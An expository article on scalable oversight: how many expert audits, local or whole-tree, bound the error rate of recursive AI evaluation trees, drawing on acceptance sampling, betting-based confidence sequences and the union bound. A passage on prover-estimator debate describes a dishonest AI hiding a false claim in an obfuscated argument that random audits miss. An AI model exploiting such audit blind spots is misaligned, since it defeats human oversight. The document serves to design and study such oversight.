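# How many expert audits bound the error of a recursive evaluation, and how to divide them across its levels

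## Recursive evaluation trees and what an expert audit measures

A recursive evaluation is a method for judging a piece of work that is too large or too technical for one person to judge alone. The evaluator splits the judgement into smaller ones, splits those again where they are still too hard, and combines the answers upward into one verdict. AI systems make most of the small judgements, and human experts have time to check only a few. The practical problem is how many judgements the experts need to check, and which ones, to have good grounds for trusting the final verdict. Work on this problem draws on scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems whose output people cannot easily check, and on the statistics of sampling, which accountants and factory inspectors use for much the same purpose.

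### Work that one person cannot judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) lists several reasons why a person may be unable to judge a result directly. The material may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. The result's effects may appear only much later, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

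Length alone can make a proof impractical for an expert to check. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version of the AI proof, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, runs to about 60,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one reading would take 2,000 hours. Mathematicians can still trust the result because the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

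Most large pieces of work have no such checker. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert review remains essential for scientific problems without reliable automatic evaluation, while AI can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them. Its AI filter cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% on average compared with a simple vote among AI judges, but experts still have to review whatever passes the filter.

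Another remedy is to split the judgement into smaller ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published machine-learning research, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. With the original researchers' help, the team broke each of 20 papers into a tree of requirements, and kept splitting until an expert could check each one in an estimated 15 minutes or less. This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. An AI judge marks each of them, and a weighted average carries the marks up the tree to a single score. On submissions that human experts had also graded, the best AI judge scored 0.83, where 1 means full agreement. That is good enough to be useful, but many of the marks at the bottom of the tree are still wrong.

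### Recursive reward modeling and its open question

Leike and colleagues proposed the best-known general scheme of this kind. It starts from reward modeling, in which a user gives feedback on what an AI agent does and a second program (the reward model) learns from that feedback to predict what the user would approve of. The agent then trains to score well with the reward model. This works only where the user can tell good results from bad.

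Recursive reward modeling extends reward modeling to harder tasks. The user trains a first agent on a task that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent's results on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. An agent can help by summarising large amounts of material or by solving sub-problems that the user has separated out. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel means reading all of it, so assistants summarise the plot, trace the characters and check the grammar, and the user judges the novel using their reports. Each assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge, and the user's share of the work shrinks at every step.

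The scheme could also fail here. Leike and colleagues call it an open question "whether errors accumulate". Small mistakes by a narrower agent might cause larger ones in the training of the next agent, or the training process might be able to dampen them. They argue that if the accumulation is bounded, the whole hierarchy can be defended by induction. The user checks the first agent directly, and a sound agent at each step then guarantees a sound agent at the next. Without a bound, the argument can fail within a few steps. If every step could double the error rate, a 1% rate at the start could reach 8% after three steps and 64% after six.

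Evidence since then has been mixed. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of the idea at OpenAI. A model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised the summaries, until a single summary covered the whole book. Human labellers rated the book summaries well below the summaries at any single step, and Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

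*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that late judgements in its own AI pipeline had an error rate 16 percentage points higher after faulty early steps than after clean ones. Early faults were rare, though, so they accounted for only a small part of all later errors. Errors also clustered in particular papers, so part of the gap may reflect difficult papers rather than early errors causing later ones.

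*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a trusted system overseeing a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer at the next level. With a gap of 400 points between the two on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, oversight in the model succeeded in 51.7% of cases in a debate game but in only about 10% in games about hidden flaws in code and about war. Success fell further as the gap widened.

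Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that schemes such as recursive reward modeling still leave some sub-judgements that experts find hard, and have no good way to recombine answers that share errors.

Experts can audit a particular set of evaluations to measure how often the final verdict is wrong, whether or not errors accumulate in general. This is a more modest goal than that of the induction argument.

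### Terms

Wu and colleagues use the ordinary vocabulary of trees, and it suits evaluations as well.

- **Evaluation tree**: the nested set of judgements that one recursive evaluation makes, with the final verdict at the root and the smallest judgements at the leaves.
- **Node**: one judgement in the tree. A leaf works from the original material, and every other node works from the answers of the nodes directly below it.
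- **Height and depth**: height counts steps up from the leaves and depth counts steps down from the root. In a tree of height 3, a leaf has height 0 and the root has depth 0. A **level** is all the nodes of one height.
- **Local error**: a node's answer is wrong given the inputs that node received, whether or not those inputs were right.
- **Top-level error rate**: the share of trees whose final verdict is wrong when judged against the original material.
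- **Influence**, written λ: the probability that a local error at a given level makes the root verdict wrong.

Suppose a leaf misreads a medical report and gives the size of a trial as 400 patients when it was 40. The node above reasonably concludes that the trial was large. Only the leaf has made a local error, although both answers are false. The mistake may make the verdict wrong, or it may have no effect because the verdict doesn't depend on that trial.

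### Local audits and whole-tree audits

In a **local audit**, an expert checks one node's answer against the inputs that node received. Wu and colleagues' labellers worked this way, judging each summary only against the text the model was given, not the part of the book that text came from. This kept the task short, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that letting labellers go back to the book might have helped with the accumulation of errors.

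In a **whole-tree audit**, an expert checks the root verdict against all the original material and ignores the AI's intermediate answers. This measures the top-level error rate directly, but it takes up the time that the tree was meant to save.

A local audit takes far less expert time and shows which node made an error. But it measures only local error rates, so estimating the top-level rate also requires an argument about how errors spread up the tree. It can also miss a wrong verdict, because a verdict can be wrong even when no node has made a local error. Wu and colleagues describe a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. An expert who saw only the passage might well have accepted that summary. Some of these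 failures can't be traced to any one node. For example, many small hints of love or resentment may add up to the main theme of a book, even though each is too minor for a chapter summary. Leike and colleagues similarly note that the split must cover every aspect of the work, since nobody judges an aspect that it leaves out.

Bowkis and colleagues add the case of shared assumptions. Ten research papers may each be sound as far as they go, but if all ten rest on the same doubtful premise, a node that treats them as independent evidence will reach an overconfident conclusion. A careful local auditor could catch that mistake only if the inputs mention the premise. Local audits therefore bound the top-level error rate only when combined with a separate check on how the tree divides the work, and whole-tree audits are the obvious candidate.

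### Why the expert works without AI help

Both audits call for an **unassisted** expert, who reaches a judgement without an AI-written summary of the material, a suggested answer or an AI's explanation. In a local audit above the leaves, the expert is still unassisted even though the inputs are AI answers, because the expert takes those inputs as given and checks only whether the node's answer follows from them, so a false input cannot corrupt the check.

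The rule exists because experts with AI help tend to repeat the AI's mistakes, which the audit is meant to count. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI. On questions the model Sonnet got wrong, committees of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw the model's three best answers, with a short rationale for each, were right 20.6% of the time. On questions Sonnet got right, the help raised accuracy by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it.

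This help would seriously weaken an audit. If a system erred on 10% of items, auditors like these would find errors on about 3.7% of items unaided and about 2.1% with help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause, and their raters were paid online workers rather than experts. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found something similar in fact-checking. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters.

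An answer key can also contain the same errors as the AI, so that anyone who agrees with the AI on them is scored as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI assistant trained on a public archive's labels. The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when they were scored against labels from the same archive. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the archive's labels or the AI's predictions. When the students were scored against the panel's grades on the 27 images it could classify, the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant (78.4% to 80.8%).

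Unassisted experts can be wrong. Before discussing the cases, the three members of that panel agreed on the exact grade only slightly more than chance would predict. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because training an AI on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. An audit therefore measures how often an expert would call the answer wrong, which matches the true error rate only to the extent that the expert is right.

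### The running example

Every calculation that follows uses the same figures. An evaluator has 10,000 evaluation trees, each of which produces a verdict, either right or wrong, on one book-length document.

| Height | Nodes per tree | Nodes in all trees | Minutes per local audit | Local error rate | Average local errors per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | 2,000,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
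| 1 | 20 | 200,000 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 30,000 | 15 | 1% | 0.03 |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 10,000 | 45 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Whole tree | 224 | 2,240,000 | 780 (whole-tree audit) | | 0.55 |

The tree's shape comes from Wu and colleagues, whose books split on average into about 200 leaves and 20 nodes at height 1, in trees that typically reached height 3. The three nodes at height 2 follow from their limit of about eight inputs per node at that level. Two of the audit times also rest on their measurements. A labeller needed 4 minutes to read a leaf passage and compare two summaries of it, and roughly 13 hours to read a whole book and write a summary. Even these two times are stand-ins, because summarising a book is a different job from auditing a verdict on it. The other three audit times, all four error rates and the number of trees are illustrative assumptions.

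The leaves have the lowest error rate but produce almost three quarters of the local errors because there are so many of them. Whole-tree audits of all 10,000 trees would take 130,000 hours. Checking every node of a single tree locally would take nearly 17 hours, which is longer than a whole-tree audit, so local audits save time only if the expert checks a small part of each tree. The average of 0.55 local errors per tree does not determine how many verdicts are wrong, because that also depends on how often a local error overturns the verdict. About 1% of verdicts would be wrong if one local error in fifty did so, and the share would be much larger if every one did.

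### What the audit has to establish

The evaluator first chooses the **tolerated error rate**, *t*, which is the largest acceptable top-level error rate, and δ (delta), which is the largest acceptable chance that the audit passes a system whose error rate is above *t*. **Confidence** is one minus δ, so a δ of 5% means 95% confidence. The evaluator then looks for the sample of expert audits that takes the fewest expert hours and still lets the evaluator state, with that confidence, that the top-level error rate is at most *t*.

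An audit that fails every system never passes a bad one and requires no expert work, so a useful audit must also usually pass good systems.

An expert audit can bound the error only if the expert checks randomly chosen nodes or trees and the evaluator knows the probability of choosing each one. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 20 trees will contain no wrong verdicts about 36% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the error rate is below 5%. With 100 trees the chance is about 0.6%, so finding none is strong evidence that the rate is lower.

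These calculations don't hold if the evaluator picks the trees that look suspicious or are quick to read. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that auditing mostly a model's low-confidence answers can under-represent its confident mistakes. It recommends using the model's confidence only to sort answers into groups, then sampling from every group. An evaluator also can't reuse an error rate from an earlier audit of a different system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge's error rate can depend on the work it is judging, and recommends a new random sample with known selection probabilities.

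Confidence describes the procedure rather than any single result. At 95% confidence, an evaluator who audited many systems that were all worse than *t* would wrongly pass at most one in twenty. This does not mean that the system at hand has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how common good systems are.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how large the sample must be and how to divide it among the levels. Mathematical results give exact sample sizes, but only under stated assumptions, such as an expert who makes no mistakes. In simulated audits, researchers start with AI answers whose correctness they already know and reveal it only for the sampled items. They repeat this many times to see how often the stated bound holds. This tests a method on real patterns of AI error, but an answer key replaces the expert. Experiments with human judges fill this gap by measuring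 how long a check takes at each level and how often the checker is right. Audits in practice can show what organisations manage to do with real budgets and real experts, but usually nobody knows the true error rate, so a false bound could go unnoticed.

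## Theory: how many audits bound a single error rate

In the simplest audit, the evaluator draws items at random from one population and the expert marks each one right or wrong. The population might be the 10,000 verdicts of the running example, each needing a whole-tree audit, or all the judgements at one level, each needing a local audit. The calculations assume that the expert never makes a mistake, and they do not cover samples that mix several levels.

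### Samples without errors

Suppose a share *p* of the verdicts is wrong. One random audit finds a correct verdict with probability 1 − p, so n audits find no error at all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the system is worse than *t*, that probability is below (1 − t)ⁿ. The evaluator needs the smallest n for which (1 − t)ⁿ is no larger than δ, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln δ / ln(1 − t), rounded up.

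At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives the following numbers.

| Tolerated error rate | Audits, all without error | Hours, if whole-tree audits (13 hours each) | Hours, if leaf audits (4 minutes each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 767 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,887 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 38,935 | 200 |

The last column is cheap because it bounds only the local error rate of the leaves, which is not the top-level error rate.

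At 95% confidence, the number of audits needed is about 3 divided by the tolerated error rate *t*. Reducing *t* tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many audits. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect, increasing the number from 59 to 90 when *t* is 5%. The formula does not depend on population size, so 59 audits work as well for a million trees as for a thousand.

Factories needed this kind of rule long before AI evaluators did. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, asked how much inspection the Bell telephone system should pay for when goods arrived in batches, or lots. They fixed a tolerated percentage of defective pieces and a "consumer's risk", the probability of accepting a lot with exactly that percentage. This probability is the δ of an audit. Buyers would have preferred a promise about the share of delivered lots that were bad,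 but that required knowing how often producers submitted bad lots, and Dodge and Romig had no reliable information about this.

### Good systems that fail

The 59-audit plan protects the evaluator against bad systems, but it also rejects many good ones. A system with a true error rate of 1%, one fifth of the tolerated rate *t* = 5%, gets through 59 audits without an error only 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). For small error rates, the chance of passing is close to δ raised to the power p/t, so a longer plan with a stricter *t* rejects systems at the same fraction of *t* about as often. A system at half the tolerated rate passes about 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a system needs an error rate of about *t*/28.

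The remedy is to audit more items and forgive a few errors. Dodge and Romig called the largest number of errors that a passing sample may contain the **acceptance number**. With acceptance number c, the chance that a system with error rate p passes is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to c,

where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i items out of n. The evaluator raises n until this sum, with p set to *t*, drops to δ. For one allowed error and a *t* of 5%, that happens at 93 audits: the chance of no errors is 0.8% and the chance of exactly one is 4.2%, which together make 5.0%. Two allowed errors need 124 audits.

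The next table shows how often systems of different quality would pass four such plans. A system with a 5% error rate would pass each plan at most 5% of the time.

| True error rate | 59 audits, no errors | 93 audits, up to 1 | 124 audits, up to 2 | 208 audits, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

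Each column follows the plan's **operating characteristic curve**, which gives the probability of passing at each true error rate. The online textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that an ideal plan would always pass when the true error rate is within the agreed limit and never when it is above, which requires checking every item. A larger sample brings the curve closer to this ideal.

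The right acceptance number depends on how much extra inspection a failed sample causes. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, calculated this for lots of 1,000 pieces, with a tolerated rate of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a usual defect rate of 0.45%. If a sample failed, inspectors checked the rest of the lot. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed was the smallest, but 29% of ordinary lots failed it, so inspectors checked 340 pieces per lot on average. With a sample of 170 and two defects allowed, only 4% failed and the average fell to 205. Beyond that point, larger samples added more inspection than they avoided.

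A failed audit is harder to recover from in the running example, because checking every tree is infeasible. An evaluator would more likely repair the system and audit it again, which also takes a lot of work. The 124-audit plan takes 845 hours more than the 59-audit plan, but the extra time is probably worthwhile because it cuts the chance of wrongly failing a system with a 1% error rate from 45% to 13%. If the true error rate is closer to 3%, the system will fail even the 208-audit plan more often than not.

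### Exact bounds and finite batches

An acceptance number gives only a decision to accept or reject. NIST's handbook page *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the method is for deciding about a lot, not for estimating its quality. An evaluator often also wants a bound on the error rate. After finding k errors in n audits, the evaluator can solve the same binomial sum for the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ. At any higher rate, k or fewer errors would be even less likely. This rate is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound. Statisticians call it exact because it comes from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

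Suppose the evaluator planned 59 audits and found one error. The observed rate is 1.7%, but the exact upper bound at 95% confidence is 7.8%. The same result supports a claim of "at most 5%" with only 80% confidence. The engineering site Accendo Reliability calls it bad practice to change the confidence level after a failure, as the evaluator would by settling for 80% here. The evaluator can still honestly report the 7.8% bound.

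The binomial formula assumes that audits are drawn from an infinite batch. In a finite batch, the expert does not audit the same tree twice, so each correct verdict slightly raises the share of wrong ones among those left. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If D of the N trees in a batch have wrong verdicts, the chance that n audits find no errors is C(N − D, n) / C(N, n). In a batch of 10,000, a rate above 5% means at least 501 wrong verdicts, and the evaluator still needs 59 clean audits. For 1% the number falls from 299 to 291, and for 0.1% from 2,995 to 2,383. The reduction is substantial only when the sample is a large part of the batch. In a batch of 200 trees, 47 clean audits are enough for a *t* of 5%.

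Some evaluators instead use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. For a margin of ε, it requires n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) audits. With a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 599.15, which rounds up to 600 audits, ten times as many as the zero-error rule. The inequality has to hold even for an error rate near 50%, where samples vary most, so its bound is loose when errors are rare. If 600 audits found no errors, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error rate at 5%, while the exact binomial method would bound it at 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when the expert gives a score between 0 and 1, because the binomial method covers only right and wrong.

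### Errors that share a tree

All of these formulas assume that audits are independent. That assumption fails if an expert audits many nodes in each of a few trees, because a difficult document can cause errors throughout its tree. *CoCoReviewBench* found that errors clustered in particular papers.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the **design effect**, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of nodes audited per tree and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in the same tree. When ρ is 0, nodes in the same tree are no more alike than nodes in different trees, and when ρ is 1, the nodes of a tree are all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the number of independent audits that would estimate the error rate equally well.

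With 300 leaf audits, ten in each of 30 trees, and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the audits are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. This is only a guide for a plan that requires zero errors, because the chance of a clean sample depends on exactly how errors cluster within trees. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate produces 300 clean audits 5% of the time. In a common model where each tree has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a ρ of 0.2 raises that chance to about 20%. If the leaves within each tree were either all right or all wrong, the 300 audits would be equivalent to 30 independent ones, and the chance would be 74%.

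Auditing one node per tree avoids the problem for any ρ. Cho and Sun (2026) take a similar approach in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* to test rules for releasing AI answers without review. Their system may revise an answer many times, but the expert judges only one answer per task, so their exact binomial test requires independence between tasks but not between revisions within a task.

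One node per tree can still be wasteful, because opening a tree takes time: the expert has to find the document and learn what the evaluation is about. Suppose that costs *a* minutes and each node then costs *b*. Multiplying the cost per audited node, (a + bm)/m, by the design effect gives the cost of one independent audit's worth of information. It is lowest when

m = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If opening a tree takes 20 minutes, a leaf takes 4 minutes and ρ is 0.2, the best m is about 4.5. To match 299 independent audits, the expert would need 120 hours at one leaf per tree, 72 hours at four or five, 84 hours at ten and 120 hours at twenty. A lower ρ raises the best m, to about ten when ρ is 0.05. The opening time and both values of ρ are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot audit. If ρ is unknown, auditing only a few nodes per tree is safer.

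### This batch and future batches

Errors in different trees can also share a cause. If one AI model produces all the nodes, a single misunderstanding of the instructions could make hundreds of verdicts wrong.

This does not harm a simple random sample from a finished batch, in which every possible set of n items is equally likely to be selected. Each verdict in the batch is already right or wrong, and the hypergeometric formula uses only the number of wrong ones, so it makes no difference why they are wrong or whether they have a common cause. If one misreading has made 501 of 10,000 verdicts wrong, 59 random audits will find at least one of them more than 95% of the time.

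A claim about future trees is much harder to support. Suppose a system produces one batch a month. In three months out of four, 0.5% of its verdicts are wrong, and in the fourth a change in the documents triggers a shared fault that makes 20% wrong. The long-run error rate is 5.4%, which is too high. But the system passes an audit of 59 trees from one randomly chosen month about 56% of the time, because good months are common and good batches usually pass. The pass is correct for those batches but gives the evaluator very little evidence about the next one.

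For a claim of that kind, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of separate batches than to the number of trees, so the zero-error rule now applies to batches. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of batches have such a fault, the evaluator would need 59 batches without one. At one batch a month, that takes almost five years.

For a steady stream of lots, Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables include plans that limit the average percentage of defects remaining after inspection, whatever quality the producer sends. Inspectors check every piece of a failed lot and correct the defects they find. The average is highest at intermediate quality, because good lots have few defects to begin with and bad lots mostly fail and get corrected. Under the 59-audit plan, the average share of wrong verdicts remaining is at most about 0.6%, reached when the starting error rate is near 1.7%.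 At that rate, however, 63% of batches would fail and need a complete check, which is hardly practical when each tree takes 13 hours.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data, and agents trained against one reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases too, and experts with the same training may all miss the same thing. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that a group of results can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. The design effect would miss this because it counts only pairwise correlation. They did not measure the correlation, so they give no value of ρ to put into the formula.

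### Why early looks break the guarantee

The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator fixed the plan in advance. Suppose an evaluator starts with the 59-audit plan, finds one error, and extends the sample to 93 because that plan allows one error. After a second error, the evaluator extends it again to 124. Each plan on its own passes a system with a 5% error rate at most 5% of the time. Used one after another, they pass it 9.3% of the time, because the system gets three chances.

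The chance of a false positive rises with each extra look at the results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a person who checks an ordinary significance test after every new observation, and continues indefinitely, is certain to get a false positive eventually. Stopping early to fail a system is harmless, however. In the 124-audit plan, the expert can stop at the third error because the system will fail whatever the remaining audits show.

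Testing many versions of a system creates the same problem. If an evaluator audits ten bad systems, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 40% of the time. The simplest fix is to divide δ by ten, which raises the zero-error sample from 59 to 104 for each version. Cho and Sun use a similar correction that needs fewer audits for their release rules. In a test on questions about financial reports, they tolerated a 5% error rate among released answers. As expert evaluations accumulated, the share of questions that the AI could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24%, while the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. The gap between 1.2% and 5% shows how cautious a guarantee based on few expert labels can be.

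### Plans with more than one look

An evaluator who plans to check the results more than once can divide the allowed risk of wrongly passing the system among the checks in advance. One valid plan passes the system after 72 audits with no errors, or after 110 audits with at most one. Each check carries a risk of at most 2.5%, so the total risk is at most 5%.

Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper develops this idea as double sampling, in which inspectors take a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for lots of 1,000. If inspectors check 134 items and accept the lot when at most three are defective, they accept a 5%-defective lot about 8% of the time. The risk is the same if they check 88 items first, then another 88 only if two or three of the first are defective. This double plan needs only about 106 inspections on average when 1% of the lot is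 defective. The second sample adds delay, which matters if each round means finding experts who have days to spare.

Anytime-valid methods go further and let the evaluator stop after any audit, for any reason. They work like a betting game in which the evaluator starts with one unit of money and, before each audit, bets that the system's error rate is below *t*. If *t* is 5% and the evaluator guesses that the true rate is 1%, a correct verdict multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

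If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the evaluator can expect no profit. With a worse system, the evaluator loses money on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the evaluator can therefore pass the system as soon as the money reaches 20 and still have 95% confidence, however often the total was checked. Zhou and colleagues call a running total with this property an e-process.

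Under this bet the system passes after 73 audits with no errors, 113 with one error or 153 with two, compared with 59, 93 and 124 under the fixed plans. In return for the extra audits, the evaluator can continue after an unlucky start. A system with a true error rate of 1% would be sure to pass eventually, after about 120 audits on average, while the fixed 124-audit plan would pass it only 87% of the time.

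The guess of 1% affects the speed of the audit but not its validity. Under this bet, one error cancels the gains from 39 correct verdicts. At a true rate of 3%, an error would turn up about once in every 33 audits, so the money would tend to shrink and the system would have only about an even chance of ever passing. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test a version that re-estimates the rate before each bet, using only earlier results. An evaluator can also bet everything on a perfect system, which is equivalent to the zero-error rule. The money then reaches 20 after 59 correct verdicts, but one error wipes it out.

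*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) adapts the betting method to a finite batch for use in election audits, where officials check paper ballots by hand until the evidence confirms the announced winner or they have counted every ballot. The method produces a **confidence sequence**, a series of bounds updated after each ballot that are all correct together with the chosen confidence. An official can therefore continue after reaching the required confidence without weakening the guarantee. The method also adjusts the bet for the ballots already drawn. In a batch of 10,000 trees with 500 wrong verdicts, 1,000 audits that found no errors would leave all 500 among the remaining 9,000, an error rate of 5.6%, so each further correct verdict would count slightly more against the claim that the batch is bad.

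### Choosing which items to audit as results come in

Anytime-valid methods let an evaluator audit without fixing the sample size in advance, but estimating the average error rate still requires a random sample. Zhou and colleagues let their auditor search for difficult cases, so they test a different claim, that every sizeable subgroup of cases meets a minimum standard.

One of their tests used an AI pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and, with a required accuracy of 83%, could show that the pipeline was not reliable in every category. Some of their experiments reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Showing that a system is good takes longer and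 depends on how well the auditor searches. In their simulations, weak search strategies often passed systems that had a bad subgroup. For an evaluation tree, this kind of audit is good for finding the documents on which the system fails, but it does not replace the random sample.

An evaluator can favour suspicious items and still estimate the average by recording each item's probability of being audited and dividing its result by that probability. An error that had a one-in-ten chance of being audited counts as ten. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026) combines this weighting with a confidence sequence to choose the best of several systems, sending more human audits to the cases where the AI judge is least reliable. Without the correction, the procedure can keep choosing the wrong system even with unlimited AI scores.

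Selective auditing uses experts to correct errors as well as to count them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending an expert every decision below a confidence threshold, along with a random fraction of the rest. The threshold moves up or down after each error the expert finds, to keep the share of the AI's errors that escape audit close to a chosen level. If that level is 10% and the AI errs on 20% of decisions, about 2% of the final decisions are wrong.

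The guarantee makes no assumptions about how the decisions arise, so it still holds when errors share causes or the system changes. But it concerns expected numbers of errors and is weak when errors are rare. The possible deviation from the chosen level includes a term equal to 1 divided by the product of the random-check rate and the expected number of errors. With 10,000 verdicts, 100 errors and a 5% random-check rate, that term alone is 20 percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a different error measure for such cases. For a system that is already good, a random sample with an exact bound gives a firmer guarantee.

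Another method limits the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a developer who tests a system, repairs each fault that appears and must decide when to stop. The classic Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Five such types in 200 tests would give an estimate of 2.5%.

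Li and colleagues turn this into an upper bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops testing. The chance of a new failure type starts high and falls as testing goes on, so a bet placed only at the start could lose nearly everything on the early failures. Their method divides its stake among many possible starting times. It gave tighter bounds on records of real coding sessions than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks. The method suits an evaluator who repairs shared faults between audits. Its bound does not cover failures of a known type that the developer failed to repair, so the evaluator still needs a fresh random sample from the repaired system to bound its total error rate.

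## Theory: from errors at the nodes to errors in the final verdict

A local audit of one leaf takes 4 minutes and an audit of a whole tree takes 13 hours, which is a reason to sample nodes instead of trees. How much we can infer about the verdicts from a sample of nodes depends on how far a wrong answer propagates up the tree.

### Why a low node error rate is not enough

Suppose an expert checks 299 nodes, drawn at random from all 2,240,000, and finds no errors. The evaluator can then state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the nodes are wrong. But each tree has 224 nodes, so a 1% error rate means more than two errors per tree on average, and every tree could contain at least one.

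The errors may also be concentrated at the roots. If every root had a local error and every other node were correct, the average node error rate would be only 1 in 224, or 0.45%, yet all 10,000 verdicts would be wrong. A random sample of 299 nodes would contain no root, and so no error, 26% of the time.

A single bad leaf does the same damage when the verdict depends on every leaf. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge. A dishonest AI claims that a very large number is prime. It splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, so at least one of the claims about intervals must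 be false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find which one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Nearly all of its leaves are right, so a random sample would usually contain no errors.

### The union bound

One assumption is enough to get from nodes to verdicts: a tree with no local errors gives the right verdict. Every wrong verdict then has at least one local error somewhere in its tree, so there cannot be more wrong verdicts than local errors. Dividing both by the number of trees gives

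top-level error rate ≤ Σ nₕ pₕ,

where nₕ is the number of nodes per tree at height h, pₕ is their local error rate, and the sum runs over all levels. This is the **union bound**. It holds however the errors are correlated.

For the running example the sum is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.55, so at most 55% of verdicts are wrong. The true figure is probably much lower. If errors were independent, 42% of trees would contain at least one, and if they came in clusters of ten, only 5.5% would. The bound is close to the truth only when errors rarely share a tree and nearly every error makes the verdict wrong.

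That can happen in a chain where each stage depends on the one before. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that an idealised chain of three AI judges, each right 85% of the time, gives a wrong result 39% of the time if every stage has to be right. The union bound gives 45%.

To show with the union bound that the top-level error rate is at most 5%, the evaluator must show that trees contain at most 0.05 local errors on average. With 224 nodes per tree, the average node error rate must be below about 0.022%. By the zero-error rule, showing this takes about 13,400 random local audits without an error. At an average of 4.5 minutes each, these audits take roughly 1,000 expert hours. The direct method, 59 clean whole-tree audits, takes about 770 hours.

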